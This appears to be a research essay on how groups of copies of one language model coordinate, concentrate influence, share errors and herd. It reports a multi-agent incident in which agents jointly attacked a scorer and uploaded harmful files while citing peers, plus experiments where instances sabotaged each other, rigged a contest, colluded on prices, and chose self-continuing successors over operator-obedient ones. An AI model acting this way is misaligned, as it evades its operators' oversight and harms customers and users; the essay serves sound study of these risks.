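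Agents also used their peers' behaviour as a justification. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents continued because their peers had already begun, but adds that it is not yet clear how strong this effect is.

Around 01:30 on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because of something outside the group. All 11 agents that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning, and the attack slowed. Because so many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, the effect of losing the coordinators cannot be separated from the effect of losing the others, and the slowdown does not show whether the group depended on its leaders.

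### The agent that declined

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part in the attack. It concluded that another agent was probably using a Hugging Face account to upload harmful files, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. They quote only its private reasoning and mention no attempt to dissuade the others. If the agent didn't post its refusal on the board, the refusal couldn't have influenced the agents who read the board.

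A public objection could stop an agent, at least on a narrow question. One agent had found a way to send email and considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset, but first asked the board for consent. 38148c, the agent that had found the credentials, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). The first agent obeyed, but the veto did not slow the attack itself.

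Objections were much rarer in the July transcripts than in the DeepMind experiment, where 24 of 100 agents protested. The investigators found between three and six July agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so. The models and tasks differed between the two cases. The DeepMind agents also had a feedback channel that they believed the organisers were reading, while some of the July agents saw no easy way to report anything.

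### How concentrated influence was

Wijk and colleagues do not report how many posts each agent wrote or how many readers it had. They
 therefore leave the claim that a small minority had most of the influence as an inference from the assignments, the recruiting and the sudden turn towards Hugging Face. Almost any account that investigators put together from the most interesting transcripts would feature a few leading agents, as this one does.

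The investigators list how many messages each agent signed on July 13. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. The most active agent signed 21% of them, and the top five signed 61%. Overall, the signed messages were about as concentrated as if 10 agents had contributed equally. But these 429 messages were less than 1% of the board's messages, and they came from agents with a particular reason to prove their identity.

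Wijk and colleagues also came close to measuring realized influence. An AI model scored each reading of a message from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the reader did. They report that traffic is "highly concentrated" when weighted by the square of this score. Squaring makes one reading with a score of 5 count as much as 25 readings with a score of 1, so the weighting itself would produce some concentration. The highest-scoring message was a bundle of code, which suggests that agents may have gained influence by supplying tools as well as by giving orders.

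The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine and could redact anything not already public. It allowed them to publish only 30 excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, and they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on the board, to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which directly affects judgments about who influenced whom. The order of some events is also uncertain. The reconstructed times were usually accurate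 to within a minute, but one was about nine hours off.

A better measurement seems possible with the investigators' data. In a random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and they matched many important messages to the agents that read them. Someone with access to these records could count each agent's posts and estimate how many other agents acted on them. Finding out what would have happened without a particular agent is harder, because it would require running the group again, and OpenAI has deactivated the research model that most of the agents used.

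## Whether shared goals make unequal influence harmless

People worry about powerful colleagues partly because those colleagues may have different goals. A finance director, for example, might use her position to protect her own department's budget. Copies of one model that share a goal have no separate interests to protect, so it may seem unimportant which of them steers the group.

### The case for not worrying

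The reassuring argument has three steps.

1. Every copy has the same goal.
2. Copies with the same goal and the same evidence would choose the same action.
3. It therefore makes no difference which copy decides, and a hub is only a division of labour.

Economists have a theory of groups like this. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) deals with groups whose members have only common interests, but who may see different things and control different actions. Suppose member i observes yᵢ and follows a rule aᵢ that turns the observation into an action. The team needs the set of rules that maximises

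E[ u(a₁(y₁), …, aₙ(yₙ), x) ]

where x is the state of the world, u is the payoff that all members share, and E is the average over everything that might happen. There is only one u, so the members have nothing to bargain over. If two of them start with the same beliefs and make the same observations, the same action is best for both, and either can decide for both. A member who receives everyone's observations can choose as well as the whole team could. When messages take time, sending them all to one member may also be cheaper than having everyone talk to everyone.

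A hub can also keep copies from duplicating each other's work, which identical copies are especially likely to do. Suppose ten copies face ten equally urgent jobs and each picks one at random. On average they will cover only about 65% of the jobs, because some copies will pick the same one. If one copy hands out the jobs, the group covers all ten.

Similar arguments appeared long before groups of language models existed. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that hypothetical programs imitating a particular person's brain could cooperate without laws to enforce their agreements if the copies had identical, stable values. Individual copies would also accept deletion if it served the shared aim. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan", and lists freedom from conflicting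 goals among its advantages. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) expects copies of one person to form clans whose members trust each other unusually well.

Some recent tests fit the argument. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on one model began building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the program the same name. Anthropic also compared groups that had a designated chief executive who gave out assignments, groups with prescribed teams, and groups that organised themselves. The structure made little difference to the games, but the games were bad in every version, so any benefit from better leadership would have been hard to detect.

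### One instruction, several goals

An operator can give every copy the same instruction without giving them the same goal. If a hundred copies are told "Finish your task", each has a different task to finish, and they could compete for the same test server. "Get all hundred tasks finished" gives them a single goal, and a copy that pursues it should sometimes put its own task aside. Copies given the first instruction are not a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, and a hub that decides which copy gets the server can favour its own task.

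Identical weights do not prevent such conflicts. Anthropic asked three instances of one model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. With every model in the test, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, and 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

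Even a truce could leave one copy with most of the influence. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the instances agreed to hold a performance contest between their programming languages. In one episode, the instance working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The other two instances lost and gave up what their users had asked for.

The test shows that a copy's instructions can give it a goal that overrides any common interest it might have with other copies from sharing the same weights. These copies had openly incompatible instructions, so the test doesn't show that copies given the same instructions would fight.

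Copies with separate goals might still cooperate because they reason alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, give this idea a mathematical form. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more. Now suppose a player believes that if it switches from cooperating to defecting, the other will make the same switch with probability b. It then expects

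b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b

points from switching, which is more than 3 only if b is below one half. For exact copies b is 1, and Kundu and colleagues prove that copies reasoning in this way must settle on the best action that all of them could take together. Philosophers dispute whether the reasoning is sound, since one copy's choice does not cause the other's.

The guarantee weakens quickly as groups get larger. If every pair of n players has similarity b, each player's payoff is at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) below what the best common action would give, where R is the difference between the player's best and worst payoffs. With b = 0.95, this maximum shortfall is 5% of R for two players, 37% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the theorem no longer rules out a large one. Copies that have read different files are not identical, so b would normally be below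 1.

Kundu and colleagues also tested nine models by telling them how similar the other player was. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity but never at 100%. The models that cooperated gave mostly self-interested reasons and rarely mentioned the total benefit to both players. Similarity led to much less cooperation when there were more than two players. Anthropic reports a related failure in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

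A supervisor can't easily tell from behaviour whether copies share a goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

### Whether instances treat each other as themselves

If every copy treated the others' tasks as its own, "finish your task" would give all the copies the same goal. Hao and Ho (2026) measured this most directly in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They described another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences to five open-weight models, then asked each model whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes.

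Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, none of which contained preferences or intentions. Versions that learned to identify with their goal answered yes 80% of the time, compared with 70% for those that learned to identify with their weights and 0% for those that learned to identify with one running process.

The training also changed how often models approved of being replaced by another copy. Before it, they approved of being shut down and replaced by an identical deployment in 47% of answers, compared with 58% for an unrelated replacement. The versions that identified with their goal approved of an identical replacement 95% of the time. Training can therefore produce the indifference that the reassuring argument assumes, but these models did not have much of it before.

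All of these were choices in imagined situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The other deployment in their question also had the same context, while copies at work usually have different contexts. Recognition might be even rarer between a copy that has spent three hours on a proof and one that has spent three hours testing code.

Two other experiments suggest that being the same model does not by itself determine how copies treat each other. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), four models played a repeated game in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Telling them that they were playing against themselves, rather than "another AI agent", sometimes raised cooperation and sometimes lowered it. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it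 did, not on whether the two were the same model.

Commentary on identity in the July 2026 incident relies on a few published excerpts. Sean Goedecke's essay *Help peer* (2026) takes its title from one agent's private reasoning. The agent noted that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the group might find a method everyone could use. Because this agent looked for a benefit to itself, Goedecke infers that current models do not treat other instances' tasks as their own. He did not test this, and one agent's thought can't show what most of the roughly 1,200 agents were like. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the transcripts, report that the agents were also generally inclined to help their peers.

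The post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests nearly the opposite. Some agents called the group a "swarm" in their reasoning and in file names. Reading such messages may have led other agents to see themselves as members of a swarm, to defer to requests that did not help their own tasks, and to write more such messages. The author offers this as a hypothesis and says that testing it would require the full transcripts. A commenter thought it more likely that the agents were trading favours.

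If a group identity can spread through messages, the most widely read copies would have the most influence over it. A group identity could also make the group easier to hijack. Goedecke worries that if a model identified with all its copies, an outsider could persuade it by posing as one of them.

### Two copies, two logs

Copies with exactly the same goal can still need to act differently if they have seen different evidence. Suppose an operator tells a group of copies to keep a payment service running, and one night the service slows down. Copy F reads the fault log, which shows memory filling up in a way that usually means a bug. Copy S reads a security alert about a strange login.

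The group can restart the servers or isolate them. If the cause is a bug, a restart causes a 5-minute outage. If the cause is an intruder, a restart runs a program the intruder planted, and the service goes down for 240 minutes. Isolating the servers causes a 40-minute outage in either case. Restarting is the better choice only if the chance of an intruder is below about 15%.

Both copies put that chance at 10% before reading anything. The fault log's pattern is three times as likely with a bug as with an intruder, and the alert is 18 times as likely with an intruder as with a bug. The table assumes that the log and the alert are independent given the cause.

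| Evidence | Chance of an intruder | Expected outage after a restart | Outage after isolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 29 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Fault log only (F) | 4% | 13 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Security alert only (S) | 67% | 162 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Both | 40% | 99 minutes | 40 minutes |

F concludes that the group should restart, and S concludes that it should isolate. Both have reasoned correctly from what they read, and both want to keep the outage short. Suppose F is linked to 40 other copies and S to only one. F posts "memory bug, restarting", the others agree, and the servers restart before most of the copies have heard about the login. Given everything the group knew, the expected outage is 59 minutes longer with restarting than with isolating.

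Making S the hub would not work in every case. If the alert had been only three times as likely with an intruder as without one, S would still have chosen to isolate the servers, but the two pieces of evidence together would have favoured a restart. Whichever copy is better connected, the group does best if that copy collects the others' observations before it decides.

Copies often fail to pool what they know, even without a hub. In a test much like HiddenBench, Anthropic split the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents running on the same model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on the other Claude models did so only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' errors came from dividing up the evidence. This result favors one kind of hub, a copy that gathers every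 fact, because it would be in the same position as the single agent.

### Why the copies can't just agree

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem may seem to rule out a lasting disagreement like the one between F and S. It applies to two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence. If their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

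The proof starts from the set of situations that A and B commonly know they might be in. If it is common knowledge that A assigns the claim probability p, then A would assign p whatever A had observed within that set, so the claim's average probability over the whole set is p. If it is also common knowledge that B assigns it q, the same reasoning makes the average q. Both averages use the same set and the same prior, so p equals q.

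Copies of one model probably come closer to having a common prior than any two people do, but common knowledge is much harder for them to achieve. When S posts its estimate on a message board, S does not know whether F has read it. If F reads it, F may not know whether S knows that. A large memory that no copy reads in full, such as the July board, cannot give the copies common knowledge. In the payment example, F may restart the servers before it has seen S's estimate.

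Agreement would not always help, either. Suppose one program writes a file and another reads it, and each was equally likely to use the old format or the new one. One copy has looked at the writing program and another at the reading program. Each copy gives a 50% probability that the two programs will work together, because it knows only one format. The copies can make these estimates common knowledge and agree, yet learn nothing from each other. If each had posted the format it saw, both would have known whether the programs work together. Aumann's theorem is about agreement on a probability, which two copies can reach without using all the evidence they have between them.

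### Goals that drift

Copies that start with the same goal may not keep it. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions, over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents they tested drifted more on long tasks that required them to adapt and pressured them to do something else.

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better, but they can pick up drift from another agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. The team then had models take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued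 to drift. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

A model's own record can have the same effect. In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then instructed it to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch.

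A hub whose goal had drifted could therefore pass the new goal on to copies that continue its work. The effect may well be weaker for copies that only read the hub's notes, because the models in these experiments received the whole drifted record as their own history. The models are also about a year old.

Shulman expected that experience would change copies' values, and suggested deleting each copy after a short time and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state. An operator can do this with language models by starting new contexts. But a fresh copy may inherit the changed values if it continues from its predecessor's record, and it loses what the predecessor learned if it doesn't. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson similarly objects that copies get better at different jobs by adapting to them, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind.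 He also doubts that shared values are enough to make a group work well, writing that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination".

### When people do not share the goal

Unequal influence can be harmless to the copies' goal and still harm people. In one Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices through a public list when they had no direct channel. Their cooperation came at customers' expense. In July, too, many agents shared the aim of getting past the scorer, although OpenAI did not share that aim.

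If the copies share a goal that people reject, removing the hub may achieve little, because its replacement would have the same goal. Shulman warned that groups of copies with matching values could make it easier to override human values, though he also thought they might help solve global problems.

Training copies to identify with each other could make this worse. Hao and Ho asked their models to configure a more capable successor. Before the extra training, 96% of the models' choices were for a successor that would follow the operator. Among the versions that identified with their goal, that share fell to 46%, and another 44% of choices made the successor a continuation of the model itself. These choices were again hypothetical, but they suggest that making copies more willing to act as one could also make them less willing to leave decisions to people.

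### Where the argument holds

The argument that shared goals make unequal influence harmless is most convincing when copies only need to agree on a convention, such as a file format, or avoid duplicating work. In these cases it makes little difference which copy decides, and a central copy that decides quickly saves time.

The claim also holds when the hub has read all the evidence relevant to the decision and can use it properly, because any other copy with that evidence would be expected to choose about equally well. On a small job, the evidence may fit into one context, and people can check a log of what the hub opened to see whether it read everything. On a large job with thousands of notes, it may be unclear which ones mattered until something goes wrong.

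A weaker version of the claim that shared goals make unequal influence harmless applies to decisions the group can check and reverse, because another copy can test a hub's decision and limit the damage if it is wrong. It does not apply to irreversible decisions, such as restarting a server that an intruder has tampered with.

Shared goals do not always make unequal influence harmless. Each copy acts on the goal as its own instructions and record describe it, and on the evidence it has read, so it can matter a great deal which copy decides. Even when unequal influence doesn't stop the copies from achieving their goals, this is reassuring to people only if they share those goals.

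## What agreement among copies proves

When many people separately reach the same answer, their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how good. Suppose that M voters (an odd number) answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability p, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability

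P = Σₖ [M! / (k! (M − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ

where k runs over every number of correct votes that makes a majority, from (M + 1)/2 to M. With eleven voters who are each right 70% of the time, P is about 92%. Whenever p is above one half, P approaches 100% as the group grows. This result is Condorcet's jury theorem.

The improvement depends on the voters making their mistakes independently. If all eleven always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single voter. Unanimity is also much weaker evidence in that case. Suppose an observer thinks yes and no equally likely, and then all eleven voters say yes. The odds in favour of yes are now about 11,000 to 1 if the voters are independent, but only 7 to 3, the same as after one answer, if they always answer alike.

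### How copies can agree without communicating

Copies of one model are closer to the voters who always err together, even if they never exchange a message. Copies with the same weights, question and files have the same probability of answering correctly, though their answers can still differ by chance. That probability depends on the question, so if training left the model with a misconception about the subject, most of the copies will get it wrong.

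*Odds Law*, a 2026 mathematical paper on groups of problem solvers, shows that as a group grows, the chance of a wrong majority vote approaches the share of questions on which a single member is more likely to be wrong than right. The table compares four groups answering yes-or-no questions. In every group, each copy is right 70% of the time on average.

| How often each copy is right | Error correlation | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of a very large group is right |
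|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0 | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% on three quarters of the questions, 10% on the rest | 0.57 | 75% | 75% |
| 100% on half of the questions, 40% on the rest | 0.43 | 62% | 50% |
| 70% overall, but all copies always answer alike | 1 | 70% | 70% |

The error correlation, ρ, is 0 when mistakes are independent and 1 when the copies share every mistake. If each copy is wrong 30% of the time and ρ is 0.3, then when one copy is wrong, any other has a 51% chance of being wrong too.

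In the third group, voting makes the results worse. A single copy has a 40% chance of answering a harder question correctly, while a majority vote among very many copies has almost no chance. Yet the third group's errors are less correlated than those of the second group, where voting helps a little, so correlation alone does not determine whether a vote is worth taking.

### How often one model repeats a mistake

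Some recent experiments measure this by asking one model the same question many times. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) took eight answers per problem from two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, two wrong answers to the same question matched 61 to 65% of the time without reasoning and 74 to 77% with it. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%.

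Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of questions and both model sizes. But it also made the model wrong less often, so a vote could go badly on fewer problems. Althoubi found the two effects roughly cancelled out.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is a larger audit of how well agreement indicates correctness. In it, 53 people from a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Across all GPQA questions, the majority answer was wrong about 52% of the time, so strong agreement hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

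Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when its instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate was 42% overall and 28% when at least 80% of the answers agreed. Agreement and accuracy were positively correlated, though never strongly, in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test that Ding examined. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but in a small rerun with a fixed prompt and version, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more than the mini model's without being more accurate.

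These answers came from separate runs, so no copy could have persuaded another. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's usual preferences on each question were enough to explain agreement on wrong answers. They estimated these preferences from some runs, simulated independent draws from them, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in other runs. For five open models, the preferences explained practically all of the agreement.

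For GPT-4.1 they explained 81 to 93% on GPQA but only 59 to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The rest could come from differences between runs, such as the wording of a prompt that all 50 answers in a run shared. If so, shared starting instructions are another reason copies might make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues used Ding's data for GPT-4.1 and their own for the open models, so the gap between them and GPT-4.1 may come from how the answers were collected rather than from the models themselves.

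### Different models also share mistakes

Adding other companies' models to the group would make the answers more independent, but by less than one might expect. Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, the figures for 349 models were 42% and 13%.

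Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. Two closely related versions of Meta's Llama gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for the developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement expected by chance and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, those in the more capable groups still made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

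Similar models also tend to approve each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, and this held after the researchers accounted for how accurate the marked models were. A copy checking another copy's work is an extreme case of a model judging a similar one, though the study did not test copies working as a group.

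Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to when its members share errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

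Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so on ambiguous sentences an "error" may just be a minority reading. But the shortfall also appeared in a test where the models picked the better of two responses.

### Shared flaws and private mistakes

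Error correlation and unequal influence both reduce effective group size, and one formula can cover both. Suppose that the copies' errors all have variance σ² and that every pair of copies has the same error correlation ρ. Copy i's error can then be split into a part C that all the copies share and a private part Pᵢ. The shared part has variance ρσ², and each private part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². If the group's final view is an average with influence weights w₁ to wₙ, its error is

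w₁(C + P₁) + … + wₙ(C + Pₙ) = C + w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ

The shared part comes through in full, because the weights sum to 1. Only the private parts average out, and how well they do so depends on the weights. The variance of the final error is therefore

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) Σw²]

and the effective group size is 1 divided by the expression in square brackets. When all the weights are equal, this becomes the ordinary formula for correlated votes, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses to explain why adding agents stops helping. The table gives the effective size of an equal group and of the hub-and-spokes network from earlier.

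| Error correlation | 10 equal copies | 10 copies around a hub | 1,000 equal copies | 1,000 copies around a hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.8 | 1,000 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

When their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, ten copies around a hub provide as much evidence as 2.4 independent copies. Giving all ten equal weight raises this only to 2.7, whereas keeping the hub and making their errors independent would raise it to 5.8. A group with this correlation can't provide more evidence than 1/ρ, or 3.3, independent copies, however large it is. Kohli's figure for different models was 0.39, and copies of one model that read the same material probably share more errors than different models do.

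Hubs have a larger effect when the correlation is low and the group is large. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, a hub cuts the effective size from 9.9 to 5.0.

The group's structure also affects the two kinds of mistake differently. When the hub in the earlier file-counting example started 28 too high, the group ended 10 too high. With equal weights, it would have ended 2.8 too high. If instead every copy starts 28 too high because the model misunderstands the fault, the group ends 28 too high with or without a hub.

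When all the copies have the same flaw, shared weights therefore limit the value of consensus more than hubs do. A hub matters most when something goes wrong for only one copy, such as when it reads an out-of-date file or an instruction that an attacker has planted on a web page. Whether the problem starts in every copy or only one, the copies can all end up with the same answer.

The formula treats influence weights as fixed and applies to numerical estimates, not to every kind of vote. And ρ describes the copies' errors before they exchange messages, so it doesn't account for copies abandoning a good answer because most of the others chose something else.

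### Agreement when there is nothing to agree about

Language models often follow a majority even when the majority has no information to offer. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia showed this most clearly in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), a study of groups of up to 1,000 agents. They tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and every agent in a group ran on the same model.

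The preprint *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) describes simulations that each started with the agents evenly divided between two meaningless labels, such as "k" and "z". The software picked one agent at a time, showed it the other agents' choices listed under random names, and asked which label it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and got no reward for agreeing, and neither label was right.

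Let m be the share of agents that support the first label minus the share that support the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first label was close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose that 60% of the agents support the first label, so that m is 0.2. With β = 0 an agent chooses at random. With β = 1 it picks the first label about 60% of the time, roughly reproducing the existing split. With β = 3 it does so 77% of the time, so a small lead tends to grow.

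The physics of magnets uses the same formula, which let the team calculate when a group would agree completely. Full agreement comes quickly if β is above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below that threshold, the expected time to full agreement grows exponentially with group size. For most models β also fell as the group grew, which led to a different size limit for each model.

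| Model | Approximate limit for reaching full agreement |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | 80 agents |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 agents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not reached at 1,000 agents |

Weaker models such as Claude 3 Haiku never reached agreement, even in groups of 50. De Marzo says in a university press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, that every model followed the same law. But according to the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception and sometimes went against a small majority.

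De Marzo told ScienceAlert that these limits describe how large a group can be and still agree, not how well it can work. ScienceAlert also notes that the test left out unequal information and practical consequences. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, so the limits for current models may be quite different.

The experiment is useful here because no label is the right answer. Chance gave one label a small lead, and the copies then all settled on it. If 1,000 copies all choose "k", their agreement gives no reason to think that "k" is better than "z". This result also doesn't require a hub, since each agent saw every other agent's choice.

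A follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, uses positions that models do have preferences about. It replaces m in the formula with m + h, where h represents the model's own preference. If the majority force is strong enough and the preference weak enough, a group can settle on either side, depending on where it starts. For Gemma 3 27B, this was true of more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opinions.

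One pair was gender self-identification versus biological sex classification. Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly divided always moved towards self-identification. When 90% of the agents started on the side of biological sex classification, almost every group ended there.

Temporary pressure could have a lasting effect. In one run the researchers added 35 committed agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group changed sides and did not change back, although none of the agents remembered anything. An observer who arrived afterwards would have seen the agreement without the agents that had caused it. But when the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect.

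### Herding when copies have something to judge

The copies in these experiments had little information besides each other's choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave agents something to evaluate. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one.

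The agents worked with titles and lyrics instead of sound. They took turns, and each one picked four titles from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decided which song to recommend. The team tested 13 models. All the agents in a population ran on the same model but had different personas with their own favourite kinds of music.

For each model, one population of 1,440 agents recommended songs without seeing anyone else's recommendations, which showed the model's independent preferences. In eight further populations of 720, agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. In another eight, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

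Seeing the counts changed the results for all 13 models. Parallel populations of the same model ended up with different favourites, much as rerunning the urn process described earlier can produce a different winner. When the list was sorted by popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents (about 4% of the population) predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. This was true for every model, and those agents differed from the rest only in choosing earlier.

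On average, the models' recommendations moved further from their independent choices than people's downloads had in Music Lab. Hashemi and colleagues measured the shift with a standard statistic for the distance between two distributions. The distance was about nine times as large for the models as for people when agents saw only the counts, and about four times as large when the list was also sorted.

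More capable models resisted better. Models that don't reason before answering diverged from their independent choices 2.4 times as far as models that do with counts alone, and 3.2 times as far with a sorted list. GPT-5 came close to the human figure with a sorted list, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, did not show the same advantage as the other reasoning models.

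Better resistance did not mean recovery from an early mistake. In Music Lab, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones in 15 of 16 populations. The models showed no such consistent improvement, and their average change was close to zero when the list was sorted. Hashemi and colleagues note that the models might still have recovered in longer runs.

The comparison with people is loose, because the Music Lab participants listened to real songs and could sample as many as they liked. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all did the same task.

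De Marzo and colleagues found that capable models followed the majority more strongly, while Hashemi and colleagues found that they were less easily swayed. The difference may come from the tasks, since meaningless labels give a model no reason to resist the majority, but it can judge lyrics for itself. If so, a capable copy might hold out against a majority when it has its own evidence and follow the majority when it has none. Neither study tested the same models on both kinds of task.

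### When voting helps

Even so, taking several answers from one model and keeping the most common one often improves accuracy. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), an early version of the technique raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. In Althoubi's tests, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors that the model would have made with a single answer on mathematics problems. On the other sets of questions, it removed about 16% with reasoning and 9% without.

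Voting helps most when more copies give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Suppose a copy solves a problem 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over twelve numbers, so each appears 5% of the time. A vote among many copies will almost certainly pick the right answer, even though most copies are wrong. But if 45% of the copies make the same mistake and get the same number, the vote will pick that number. This may be why, in Ding's audit, agreement was generally a better sign of correctness on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on four-option questions.

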